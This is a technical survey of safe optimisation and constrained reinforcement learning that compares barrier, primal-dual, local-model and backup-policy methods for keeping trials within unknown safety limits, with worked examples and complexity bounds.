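- **for |θ|:** the size of the measured slope plus b + (σ′/√n)√(ln(1/δ)).

Here σ is the noise level of a single value measurement, σ′ is the noise level of a single gradient measurement, and b bounds any systematic error in the gradient. Each estimate violates its bound with probability at most δ.

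In each step, the algorithm estimates m slacks, m slack gradients and the gradient of the objective. The analysis divides the total risk equally among all these estimates over all T steps, so

δ = (total risk) / (T(2m + 1)).

A search of 1,000 steps with two limits uses 5,000 estimates, so a total risk of 1% gives a δ of 0.000002. The factor √(ln(1/δ)) rises only to 3.6, from 2.1 for a single estimate with a 1% risk.

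Suppose the slack measurements have a noise level of 0.1 and the algorithm averages 25 of them. The margin is then about 0.07, so a measured slack of 0.6 counts as 0.53. If adding a margin to the slope also raises it from 1.5 to 1.8, the allowed step length falls from 0.147 to about 0.114. If the lower bound on the slack is zero or less, the rule allows no step, and the algorithm must take more measurements before it can move.

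The first setting is safe, and as long as the bounds hold, every step leaves at least half of the current slack. All 5,000 estimates are within their bounds with probability at least 99%, so the whole path is safe with at least that probability.

Unlike SafeOpt, LB-SGD needs confidence bounds only for settings where it has just taken measurements, so it requires no kernel or RKHS norm. It still assumes that M is valid along every step, including at settings it has not tried.

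### Slopes from nearby trials

When queries return only values, LB-SGD estimates each gradient by querying points on a small sphere around the current setting x. It draws n random directions v_j, each of length 1, and computes

G = (d/n) Σ_j [ y(x + νv_j) − y(x) ] / ν · v_j,

where y is a noisy measurement and ν is the radius of the sphere. Each term gives the slope in one direction. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. Each trial measures the objective and all the slacks, so the same queries serve every gradient. The repeated measurements at x also provide the average slack.

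Usmanova and colleagues use a sphere because the more common choice, a normally distributed displacement, could place a query arbitrarily far away. Changing one parameter at a time would also keep the queries close and need somewhat fewer of them, but the number of queries would have to be a multiple of d. Random directions work with any number of queries, which helps when the application limits the trials per step.

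The queries on the sphere must be safe too, so the radius needs a bound of its own:

ν ≤ α / ( 2‖∇s(x)‖ + √(αM) ).

This is the step rule with the norm of the gradient in place of the slope, because the slack might fall fastest in the randomly chosen direction. The gradient is not available before the algorithm queries the sphere, so a user has to substitute an upper bound on the norm, such as L.

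This requirement makes slopes hard to measure close to a limit. If the slack has a gradient of length 2 and M = 2, the radius can be 0.118 at a slack of 0.6 but only 0.0024 at a slack of 0.01. If each measurement has a random error of 0.01, the error in the slope from one pair of queries is 0.12 in the first case and almost 6 in the second.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the safety of these extra queries more simply. If every setting on the path has a slack of at least cη, then every point on a sphere of radius cη/(2L) around it has a slack of at least cη/2. Their method adjusts a language model using people's judgments of its answers, and it can run both trials of a pair with the same random numbers, which removes much of the noise from the difference between them. LB-SGD assumes new noise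 in every query, because a drone, for example, cannot be flown twice in the same gust of wind.

### Dividing by a noisy slack

The main weakness of LB-SGD is that it divides by a measured slack to compute the weight η/s_i(x) in the gradient of B. With η = 0.02 and a measurement that is 0.01 too low, the weight changes from 0.040 to 0.041 at a true slack of 0.5, but doubles from 1 to 2 at a true slack of 0.02.

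Averaging the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the errors don't cancel. If the true slack is 0.02 and measurements give 0.01 and 0.03 equally often, the weights are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 instead of the correct 1. The algorithm has to average the slack measurements into an accurate estimate before it divides.

How accurate it must be determines the number of queries. For the non-convex case, with η = ε and constants left out, the argument goes as follows:

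1. The barrier lets the search come as close to a limit as a slack of about ε.
2. An error e in the slack changes the weight η/s by about ηe/s², which is e/ε at that distance. The error in the gradient of B must stay below about ε, so e can be at most about ε².
3. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise to σ/√n. Getting it down to ε² takes about σ²/ε⁴ queries in each step.
4. Near a limit, γ is about ε. Until the search stops, the gradient of B has a length of at least about ε, so each step lowers B by about γ‖∇B‖², or ε³. B can fall only by a fixed total amount, so the search takes at most about 1/ε³ steps.
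5. Multiplying the steps by the queries per step gives 1/ε⁷.

Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 128, because it requires eight times as many steps and 16 times as many queries per step. With every constant set to 1, an accuracy of 0.1 would take 1,000 steps of 10,000 queries each, compared with 30 flights in the drone's whole search.

The slopes can be estimated less accurately than the slacks. Chen and colleagues explain that an error in a slope is multiplied by only η/s, which stays below a constant, so an accuracy of about ε is enough. If the machine returns gradients, this takes about 1/ε² measurements. If it returns only values, the radius of the sphere must also shrink with ε, so estimating the slopes takes about d²/ε⁴ queries per step, which brings the total to d²/ε⁷.

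Convex problems need only about 1/ε² steps, which reduces the total to d²/ε⁶. Strongly convex problems need about 1/ε steps and less accuracy, so the total is d²/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

The constants can matter even more than the powers of ε. The guaranteed floor under the slack is cη with

c = ½ ( l / (4L(2m + 1)) )^m,

where l is the minimum rate at which the search can move away from nearby limits. For l/L = 0.5, c is about 0.02 with one limit and 0.0003 with two. The number of queries per step grows as 1/c⁴, so the second limit multiplies the bound by about 20 million. No engineer could plan a search with such a figure. The analysis is useful for showing how difficulty grows with d and ε, and much less so for predicting the number of trials.

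The barrier method is sensitive to noise, however, as Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge. In *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, Usmanova and Levy (2025) say they sought a replacement for the barrier because it needs 1/ε⁴ measurements per step.

### What the user has to know

The guarantees depend on several conditions:

- **Smoothness:** the user knows valid upper bounds on M and L for the objective and every slack.
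- **Noise:** the user knows σ, and large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution. The noise is independent from one query to the next.
- **Safe start:** the first setting has a slack clearly above zero for every limit. At zero slack, the rule would allow no step.
- **A way out:** at any setting close to one or more limits, some single direction raises all the small slacks at a rate of at least l.

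The last condition is a constraint qualification. It fails in a narrow corridor between two limits, where moving away from one means moving towards the other. It also fails if a slack levels off just above zero, because its gradient then gives no direction away from the limit. In convex problems the condition always holds, since moving towards the safe start raises every small slack. The step rule doesn't depend on the condition, so each step remains safe even if the condition fails, though the search may stall.

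A wrong value of M is more serious. Each step keeps half of the slack in reserve, so with exact measurements it stays safe even if the true M is twice the assumed value. If the true M is larger than that, a step parallel to the limit can cross it. Usmanova and colleagues point to methods for estimating such constants for neural networks, but these require the network's formula, and no such formula is available for a physical machine.

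### Changes for practical use

When Usmanova and colleagues run LB-SGD, they replace any measured slack below a small positive number a with a itself. Noise can make a measured slack zero or negative, and dividing by it would produce a huge step direction or one that points towards the limit. The replacement affects only the direction, so it doesn't reduce safety as long as the bound on the step length still uses the original measurement. Chen and colleagues divide by the lower confidence bound instead of the average, which makes the push away from the limit stronger when the slack is uncertain.

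The other change is to start with a large η and shrink it in rounds. A large η keeps the search well inside the safe region, where steps can be long and noise does little damage. Later rounds with a smaller η let the search approach an optimum on the region's boundary. In one test, η fell by 30% after every five steps. At that rate it drops from 1 to below 0.01 in 13 rounds, or 65 steps.

That test had four parameters and used only three measurements per step, far fewer than the convergence theorem requires. The safety argument still holds for such small batches, because fewer measurements lead to wider margins and shorter steps. However, the guarantee of reaching an ε-KKT point no longer applies with so few measurements.

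The user has to choose the starting η, the rate at which it shrinks, the number of steps per round and the number of queries per step. A poor choice can waste trials or end the search far from the optimum, but unlike a wrong M or σ, it does not make the step rule unsafe.

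## Primal-dual and local-model alternatives to the barrier

The barrier method needs so many measurements because it divides by a noisy slack. Primal-dual methods avoid the division by penalising lost slack at a fixed rate. Local-model methods avoid it by approximating each limit around the current setting and optimising within that approximation.

### A price on lost slack

For a single limit, the Lagrangian is

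ℒ(x, λ) = f(x) − λ s(x), with λ ≥ 0.

Each unit of lost slack adds λ, the multiplier in the KKT conditions, to ℒ. The gradient of ℒ is ∇f(x) − λ∇s(x), so λ multiplies any error in the measured slope of the slack, however close x is to the limit.

A primal-dual method alternates between minimising ℒ over x with λ fixed and updating λ, which it raises if the resulting x breaks the limit and lowers if there is slack. In a convex problem, this leads to a multiplier λ* at which the constrained optimum also minimises ℒ.

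The settings tried before the method converges may be unsafe. Take f(x) = x² subject to x − 1 ≥ 0, so that ℒ = x² − λ(x − 1). The minimiser of ℒ is x = λ/2, and the constrained optimum is x = 1, so λ* = 2. With λ = 1, the minimiser is 0.5, where the slack is −0.5. This λ is too small to keep x at the limit, because decreasing x from 1 lowers f at a rate of 2 but raises the penalty term at a rate of only 1. A method that starts with λ = 0 first tries x = 0, the unconstrained optimum, and then approaches the limit from the unsafe side.

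### Approaching the right price from above

If the problem is convex and has one limit, every multiplier at or above λ* has a safe minimiser. Usmanova and Levy use this in their algorithm SafePD, which starts with a multiplier that is too high and lowers it carefully. (With two limits, the safe combinations of multipliers are harder to describe, since a high price on one limit can push the minimiser across the other.)

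The basic version requires a strongly convex objective. Let κ be the least amount by which f curves upward, and L the Lipschitz constant of the slack. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a multiplier of at least (f(x₀) − min f) / s(x₀), where x₀ is the safe start. Minimise ℒ with a method that lowers it at every step.
2. Measure the slack at the result several times and compute a lower confidence bound, ŝ.
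3. Lower the multiplier by κŝ/(8L²), but not below zero.
4. Minimise ℒ with the new multiplier, trying only settings within ŝ/L of the current one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until λŝ is below the required accuracy.

The first step is safe because ℒ never rises above its starting value. Rearranging that condition gives

s(x) ≥ s(x₀) − (f(x₀) − f(x))/λ,

and with such a large λ, the last term can't exceed s(x₀). In the example, a start at x₀ = 3 has a slack of 2 and an objective value of 9, so λ = 4.5 is enough. Every setting where ℒ is no higher than at the start lies between 1.5 and 3, and the minimiser is 2.25. On a real machine the lowest value of f is unknown, so the user has to supply an upper bound on how much f can improve. A generous bound is safe but starts the search further from the optimum.

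Later steps are safe because they stay inside a ball of radius ŝ/L, where the Lipschitz constant guarantees that every setting is safe. SafePD lowers λ in steps small enough to keep the next minimiser inside this ball. Lowering λ by Δ changes the slope of ℒ by at most LΔ. Since ℒ curves upward by at least κ, the proof bounds the resulting shift in the minimiser by 2LΔ/κ, which is ŝ/(4L) when Δ = κŝ/(8L²). Solving the previous subproblem only approximately adds at most the same distance again. The new minimiser therefore lies within half a radius of the ball's centre, so restricting the search to the ball does not change the answer.

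In the example, κ = 2 and L = 1. The first reduction takes λ from 4.5 to 4.19 and the minimiser from 2.25 to 2.09, a move that stays well inside a ball of radius 1.25. Each reduction removes an eighth of the remaining gap between λ and 2. The slack is about 0.09 after 20 reductions and 0.006 after 40, but never reaches zero.

SafePD must estimate the slack only to within about an eighth of its size. The search stops when λŝ is about ε, so an accuracy of roughly ε is enough. This takes about 1/ε² measurements, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the barrier. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically in 1/ε, so the total for a strongly convex problem is also about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

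The user needs valid values for L, κ, the noise level and the possible improvement in f. After the first step, safety depends mainly on L. If κ is set too high, λ may fall too quickly and the minimiser may leave the ball. The queries still stay inside it, so the search is more likely to stall than to cross the limit. The proof assumes that queries return gradients. If they return only values, the extra queries needed to estimate gradients must also stay inside the ball.

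### Making other problems strongly convex

For an objective that is convex but not strongly convex, SafePD adds a small penalty on the distance from the starting point x₀, (κ/2)‖x − x₀‖². With κ = ε/R², where R bounds the distance from x₀ to the optimum, the penalty worsens the final objective value by at most ε/2.

Non-convex problems need a stronger penalty, which would distort the answer if it stayed centred on the start. SafePD therefore solves a series of modified problems, each centred on the previous result c:

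minimise f(x) + (ρ_f/2)‖x − c‖² subject to s(x) − (ρ_s/2)‖x − c‖² ≥ 0.

A function with smoothness constant M curves by at most M, so choosing ρ_f and ρ_s larger than the smoothness constants of the objective and the slack makes the modified objective strongly convex and the modified slack concave. The modified slack is never larger than the real one, so any setting that is safe in the modified problem is safe on the machine. For example, with ρ_s = 3, a setting 0.2 away from c loses 0.06 of slack in the modified problem.

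The penalty is zero at c, so c is a safe start for the next stage. Once a stage barely changes the result, the added terms have almost no slope there, and the result is an approximate KKT point of the original problem. This may take about 1/ε² stages. Each stage needs about 1/ε⁴ queries because its slack condition must hold to within about ε². The total is therefore about 1/ε⁶ queries, which is lower than the barrier's bound by a factor of 1/ε. As with the barrier, the bound requires the slack to have a clear slope near the limit.

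The method now has three nested loops. Usmanova and Levy say this makes it harder to extend to online problems, where the objective can change between trials.

SafePD handles several limits by replacing them with one, the smallest slack. This function has a kink wherever a different limit becomes the tightest, so its smoothness constant M is not finite. Smoothing the kinks over a width ν changes the function by about ν and makes M about 1/ν. Reaching an accuracy of ε requires ν to be about ε, so M grows to about 1/ε. A large M slows the final approach to λ*, and the number of queries rises by a factor of about 1/ε. SafePD keeps a better bound than the barrier for convex problems, but for non-convex problems with several limits the two bounds grow at the same rate.

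### Tests against the barrier

Usmanova and Levy compared SafePD with LB-SGD on a strongly convex problem with two parameters and one constraint. The unconstrained optimum was outside the safe region, so the best safe setting was on its boundary. Queries returned only noisy values, and Usmanova and Levy estimated the gradients from differences between these values.

They ran the problem ten times with noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, SafePD was clearly better and varied less between runs. At 0.01, the problem was almost noise-free, and the stochastic gradient descent that SafePD used for its subproblems is poorly suited to that case. The result was similar in a non-convex test with a bell-shaped objective, where LB-SGD became slower and less stable as the noise increased, and SafePD outperformed it at the higher noise level.

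The paper calls these experiments illustrative, which is fair for two synthetic problems with one limit each. They support the claim that LB-SGD is slow because it divides by a noisy slack, but they give no reason to prefer SafePD when measurements are precise. With exact measurements, LB-SGD's bound for non-convex problems improves to about 1/ε³ gradient steps, while SafePD as tested still has a bound of 1/ε⁶. A faster method for the subproblems would reduce SafePD's bound to 1/ε⁴.

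### Optimising inside a local model

LB-SGD chooses a direction and then works out how far it can safely go. SZO-QQ instead works out a region of safe settings and then picks the best one in it. *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (2022) introduced the method for convex problems, and *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to non-convex ones. SZO-QQ needs only function values, but its analysis assumes that they are exact.

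Each round starts at a setting c with positive slack:

1. Divide the smallest slack by the largest Lipschitz constant to get a distance l within which every setting is safe.
2. Change each parameter in turn by at most l/√d and query the results. The differences give an estimated gradient g_i for each slack.
3. Build the local safe set, which contains every x with s_i(c) + g_i·(x − c) − 2M_i‖x − c‖² ≥ 0 for all i.
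4. Minimise the objective over this set, with a small penalty on the distance from c, and move to the result.

If the objective f is also unknown, the method adds a parameter z and minimises z subject to z − f(x) ≥ 0. This turns the objective into another constraint, which the algorithm can model like the others.

The expression in step 3 is a quadratic lower bound on the true slack. With an exact gradient, a curvature term of M/2 would be enough. At distances beyond l, the extra curvature outweighs the error in g_i, which is at most Ml/2. At distances up to l, the Lipschitz constant guarantees safety.

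Each limit's model defines a ball, and the local safe set is the overlap of these balls. Minimising over this set is a convex problem even when the original is not, and solving it requires no further trials.

The local set is especially useful close to a limit. The next table shows how far each method can move from a slack of 0.06, with M = 2 and an exact gradient of length 1.5:

| Direction | LB-SGD | SZO-QQ |
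| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight towards the limit | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| Parallel to the limit | 0.173 | 0.122 |
| Straight away from the limit | 0.018 | 0.411 |

LB-SGD's step-size rule uses only the size of the constraint's slope, so it restricts steps away from the constraint boundary as much as steps toward it. SZO-QQ's local model also includes the slope's sign, which allows much longer steps back into the safe region.

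For non-convex problems, Guo and colleagues prove that about d²/ε² queries suffice to reach an ε-KKT point, provided the search converges to a strict local optimum and some regularity conditions hold. They compare this with a bound of d²/ε⁵ for LB-SGD, which, unlike theirs, allows for noise. The barrier's noise-free bound is about 1/ε³ steps, so the improvement over it is one power of ε.

In a simulated control problem with unknown dynamics, SZO-QQ adjusted a sequence of six two-part control inputs and lowered the cost from 6.81 to 5.96 without an unsafe query. A standard solver that knew the dynamics reached the same cost. In a simulated power network with 11 parameters and 142 limits, SZO-QQ needed about 3,200 queries to reduce the generation cost to 810, and LB-SGD needed more than 5,300. Even 3,200 queries would be far too many for the drone.

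Guo and colleagues' advice for unknown L and M is less convincing. They suggest starting with a guess and multiplying the constants by a fixed factor after every unsafe query. In one test, they started with L = M = 0.2 and doubled both each time. The search made two unsafe queries, each of which could have caused a crash on fragile hardware, then converged with L = M = 0.8, which was still too low to satisfy the theorem.

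### Staying clear of the boundary

SZO-QQ can use up nearly all its slack in one step. In the table's example, moving 0.036 straight towards the limit may leave a slack of only 0.004, so the next local set is small in most directions. The subproblems also become slow to solve when there are hundreds of limits.

*Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces SZO-LP, an algorithm that addresses both problems. It uses only the limits whose slack is at most 2ε, where ε is a margin that changes during the search. It then solves a linear program, one of the easiest kinds of optimisation problem, to find the direction in which the objective falls fastest while each of those slacks rises at a rate of at least 2ε.

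If no direction lowers the objective quickly enough, SZO-LP halves ε. The search therefore stays well inside the safe region at first and approaches the boundary later, much as LB-SGD does when it shrinks the weight of its penalty. SZO-LP sets its step length using SZO-QQ's local safe set.

On a version of the power network with 158 limits, each linear program included at most two of them. SZO-LP took 5.63 seconds to solve its first 60 subproblems, compared with 72.06 for SZO-QQ. SZO-LP also made more progress before reaching the boundary. When the smallest slack first fell below 0.005, its generation cost was 801.77, compared with 805.27 for SZO-QQ and 800.14 for a solver that knew the network. These results come from a single simulated case, and the paper does not bound the number of rounds SZO-LP may need.

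### What noise does to a local model

Neither SZO-QQ nor SZO-LP has a convergence analysis for noisy measurements. Guo and colleagues note that SZO-QQ's local set remains safe with high probability if the gradient error stays below Ml/2 with high probability. This condition is hard to meet near a constraint boundary.

With two parameters, L = M = 2 and a slack of 0.02, l is 0.01. The queries can then be at most 0.007 from the current setting, and the gradient error must stay below 0.01. If each measurement has a random error of 0.01, one pair of queries gives a slope with an error of about 2. Averaging that down to 0.01 takes at least 40,000 pairs. This number grows as 1/l⁴, the same power that makes the barrier method need so many measurements, so avoiding the logarithm does not by itself solve the noise problem when queries return only values.

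A Gaussian process could reduce the number of new measurements needed by reusing earlier ones. *BayeSQP* (Brunzema and Trimpe, 2025) uses Gaussian processes to model the values, gradients and second derivatives of the objective and constraints from function values alone. It then solves a local subproblem that accounts for the uncertainty in these models and uses the solution as its search direction. The paper presents this as a method for general black-box optimisation. Accounting for uncertainty when choosing a direction does not certify that every query is safe, as strict safety requires.

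### Unknown limits that are linear

If every limit is linear, local approximations are unnecessary, because d + 1 numbers describe each limit everywhere. *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints* (Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour, 2019) estimates these numbers by linear regression on all past measurements. Its algorithm, Safe Frank-Wolfe, finds the corner of the estimated safe region that lies furthest downhill according to the current gradient, and at step t moves a fraction 1/(t + 2) of the way there. The slack therefore shrinks roughly as 1/t, while the estimation error shrinks slightly faster as measurements accumulate. For a convex objective with exact gradients, the method needs about 1/ε steps and d³/ε² measurements of the limits. *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to non-convex objectives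 and reduced the number of measurements to about d²/ε² with exact gradients, or d²/ε⁴ with noisy ones. In both papers, the safety guarantee covers the settings the algorithm moves to, but not the nearby settings where it measures the limits, which may lie a small, fixed distance outside the safe region. On a drone, taking those measurements also means flying at those settings, so the user would have to tighten every limit enough to cover that distance.

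## Gradient-based constraints in reinforcement learning

Most of the controllers in the earlier experiments had only a few adjustable numbers. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a program that chooses a machine's next action from its current observations, and which is often a neural network with thousands of weights or more. Training the policy under a safety limit is the same problem as before, with the weights as the parameters x.

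### A budget for expected cost

The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step the machine is in some state, the policy chooses an action, and the machine receives a reward and a cost and moves to a new state. The chances of reaching each new state depend only on the current state and the action. One run from start to finish is an episode. A typical reward is progress towards a goal, and a typical cost is 1 for each collision. With a cost budget D per episode, the objective and the slack are

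f(x) = −(expected total reward of policy x)

s(x) = D − (expected total cost of policy x).

A query now means running policy x for a batch of episodes. As Usmanova and colleagues point out, this provides first-order feedback. The average totals are noisy values of f and s, and the same episodes also provide noisy gradients, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. For the expected cost C(x), the basic formula is

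∇C(x) = E[ (total cost) · Σ_t ∇ log π_x(a_t | z_t) ],

where π_x(a_t | z_t) is the probability that policy x chooses action a_t in state z_t. A step against this gradient makes the actions that occurred in costly episodes less likely. The method doesn't have to try slightly altered policies to find the slope, but it may need many episodes to average out the noise.

A policy with positive slack can still do harm in a single episode, because the budget D limits only the average cost over episodes. For example, if D = 25, a policy whose cost is 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth counts as safe, because its expected cost is 20. If the cost is 1 for an episode that ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, D is the permitted crash rate, and D = 0.01 permits about ten crashes in 1,000 training episodes.

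Rare, large costs also make the slack hard to measure. In the example with a budget of 25, the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of 60. The average over 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 6, which is more than the slack of 5.

Strict safety here requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithm runs during training has an expected cost within the budget.

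### Why Lagrangian training overshoots

Lagrangian methods do not meet this demand. These primal-dual methods adjust the multiplier λ after each policy update:

λ ← max(0, λ − q·s(x)),

where q is a small positive number. The multiplier rises only once a policy has gone over budget. Suppose λ starts at 0, the budget is 25, early policies cost 75, and q = 0.01. Each update then raises λ by 0.5. If it takes λ = 2 to hold the policy within the budget, the machine runs at least four unsafe policies first.

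*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports an overshoot in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. The robot roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. Its constraint violations then spiked because the multiplier could not rise fast enough to keep up with the robot's new skill.

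Starting with a high multiplier doesn't solve this. In simpler tasks, a starting value of 1,000 kept the policies within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. The multiplier also has to come down eventually, and the robot may learn to run after that. SafePD, Usmanova and Levy's algorithm, also starts with a high multiplier and lowers it, but it tries only settings within a certified distance of the current one.

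Choosing a fixed multiplier is no easier than adapting one. For the four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to huge costs, while with a weight of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods may violate constraints while the multiplier adapts, and says physical systems often need separate safeguards.

### Constrained policy optimisation

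Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates new multipliers for every update instead of adjusting old ones. From the current weights x_k, it looks for the change Δ that solves

minimise ∇f(x_k)·Δ subject to s(x_k) + ∇s(x_k)·Δ ≥ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ τ.

The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's action probabilities, and τ limits that alteration. The weight changes within this limit form the trust region. CPO then shortens the step, if necessary, until the estimated cost is within the budget. If no step in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes a step chosen only to lower the cost.

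SZO-QQ also optimises within a local model, but it subtracts a curvature term so that its model never overestimates the slack. CPO's straight-line model has no such margin, and its guarantee allows a violation. Even with exact expectations, the next policy's cost may exceed the budget by up to

√(2τ) · φe / (1 − φ)².

φ is the discount factor, which gives a cost t steps ahead a weight of φᵗ. e is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action instead of the old policy. With φ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the excess can be 1,400e. If e is only 0.02, the excess could be 28, more than the whole budget in the earlier example.

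Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy within the cost limit if the expectations are exact, but its steps would be too small in practice. CPO takes larger steps and loses that guarantee. In their simulations, it kept the cost close to the limit, and did so much more steadily than the Lagrangian method. They added a safety margin by including a learned prediction of danger in the cost, which almost made up for the remaining errors. However, CPO tends to settle right at its limit, which leaves no margin for estimation errors.

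### Gradients through a simulator

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, traced another weakness in CPO's cost estimate to the discount factor. Most benchmarks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode of fixed length, but CPO estimates a discounted sum over an infinite one. In a simple test, the error in the predicted change in cost was larger than the change itself.

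CGPO uses a differentiable simulator, in which each new state is a differentiable function of the previous state and action. Applying the chain rule backwards through a simulated episode gives the gradient of the episode's total cost with respect to every policy weight. CGPO uses this gradient to make a linear prediction of the next policy's cost. If the cost has smoothness constant M and the weights change by Δ, the prediction is wrong by at most (M/2)‖Δ‖².

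CGPO controls this error by keeping ‖Δ‖ small, with a trust region whose radius adapts during training. It does not subtract the error from the slack, so a step can still cross the limit. If the slack is 0.06 and falls at a rate of 1.5, with M = 2, the straight-line estimate allows a step of 0.04 directly towards the limit, but the true slack may then be −0.0016. LB-SGD would allow a step of only 0.018.

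The paper reports that CGPO satisfies constraints better than its baselines on tasks with differentiable dynamics. The method is useful for training a policy in simulation, where violations are harmless. On a physical machine, CGPO would need to differentiate a learned model, and errors in that model would affect both the gradient and the estimated slack.

### LB-SGD with 588,400 parameters

Usmanova and colleagues tested their barrier method, LB-SGD, in Safety Gym, a collection of simulated navigation tasks. A robot has to reach a goal area while avoiding obstacles, using only images from its own viewpoint. They built on LAMBDA, an existing algorithm that learns a model of the environment from such images and trains a policy of about 588,400 parameters on episodes generated by the model. LAMBDA normally handles the safety constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second penalty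 for violations to the ordinary one. They replaced this with LB-SGD, which chooses step sizes designed to preserve at least half of the current slack in the constraint.

LB-SGD needs a safe start, which an untrained network can't provide. The team therefore trained each policy on an easier task with a large goal area, then shrank the goal and continued training. They used three robots (Point, Car and Doggo), with five random seeds each. They also tested policies on the harder task without further training. These policies stayed within the cost limit but performed worse than on the easier task, so they were safe starting points with room for improvement.

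When training continued on the harder task, LB-SGD kept the policies within the limit. With the augmented Lagrangian, costs rose rapidly for all three robots after the switch, because the method had to learn a new multiplier. LB-SGD's final policies performed slightly worse, which the paper attributes to limited exploration.

The team also trained CPO on each task separately, for 10 million environment steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo. Its policies earned reasonable rewards but ended over the cost limit on both tasks with all three robots. These results are little evidence of how CPO would have handled the switch, since it did not have the same warm start.

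LB-SGD's success here is an experimental result and does not follow from its safety theorem, because several of the theorem's conditions failed or were uncertain:

- **Unbiased measurements:** the values and gradients came from a learned model, so they could be wrong in a consistent direction. Averaging more simulated episodes would not correct this.
- **Noise:** nothing ensured that large errors were as rare as the theorem requires.
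- **Smoothness:** the networks used smooth activation functions, which made the learned estimates smooth. This does not provide a valid M for the real expected cost.
- **A way out:** the paper considers this condition met because there was only one limit. But it can fail even with a single limit, if the slack levels off near zero.

The team also checked by experiment that the start was safe. The safety claim concerns the second stage of training, so an engineer would still need a safe way to do the first, for instance in a simulator.

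### Exploring under the worst plausible model

A policy that only follows the reward may never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe. SafeOpt addresses this by querying expanders. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning.

ActSafe learns a model of how actions change the machine's state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within the budget under every plausible version of the model. For example, if three plausible versions predict costs of 12, 18 and 27 and the budget is 25, ActSafe rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the budget, even though the average is 19.

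Like StageOpt, ActSafe has two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs the accepted policy that is expected to visit the most uncertain states and actions. This improves the model and lets ActSafe accept more policies. It then maximises reward. The practical version uses LB-SGD, a barrier method, to find policies within the learned model, and uses the uncertainty estimate to allow for errors in the model.

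The theorem for the idealised version guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every policy the algorithm runs has an expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the algorithm also finds a policy within ε of the best one that safe expansion can reach. The conditions include a safe starting policy, known Lipschitz constants, normally distributed noise and a bound B on the RKHS norm of the machine's dynamics. B is therefore as much of a problem here as in SafeOpt. The sufficient number of episodes is also very large and grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number by at least 64.

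As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. It incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did incur costs, though it eventually earned more reward.

For tasks with camera images, the team replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The networks start untrained, so the robot first collected 200,000 steps of data without any safety requirement. After that, ActSafe had far lower costs than the other methods, including CPO, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In three harder tasks where reward was rare, it exceeded the limit once. These are good results for policies that work from images, but a fragile machine would need a safe way to collect the initial data.

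### Handing control back to a cautious policy

ActSafe ignores the reward while it explores, so it can perform poorly during that time. SOOPER, an algorithm from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), avoids a separate exploration stage. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but not very good, trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A new policy controls the machine until it gets too close to the budget, and then the prior policy takes over.

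Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

(cost so far) + φᵗ · Q(z_t, a_t) < D.

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the machine takes action a_t in state z_t and then follows the prior policy. Ignoring the discount, suppose the episode has already cost 10 and the budget is 25. An action with Q = 12 is allowed because the total would be 22, but with Q = 16 the total would be 26, so the prior policy chooses the action instead. GoSafe also switches to a backup when a trial becomes dangerous, but SOOPER does this with network policies and updates its estimate of the backup's cost as the model improves.

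The new policy trains on episodes generated by a learned model. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior policy would take over, and the new policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned. The new policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. This makes the constrained problem unconstrained, with no multiplier to adjust. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration during normal training.

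Under conditions similar to ActSafe's, every episode meets the expected-cost limit with high probability. The prior policy also has to meet a demanding condition: from every state, its expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. A cautious driving policy might be safe from the starting line but unable to recover a car that another policy has sent into a skid. The learning guarantee bounds the total reward lost over N episodes by a multiple of

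Γ^(7/2) · √N,

where Γ is the information gain. The average loss per episode is sure to vanish only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which depends on the kernel.

Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies under altered physics in five simulated tasks, then continued training under the true physics. They ran each experiment with five seeds and recorded the highest average cost during training, usually estimated from 128 episodes. In the main comparison, only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks. The other methods included a Lagrangian method and SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy. SOOPER earned the most reward in a wider comparison that included a log-barrier method.

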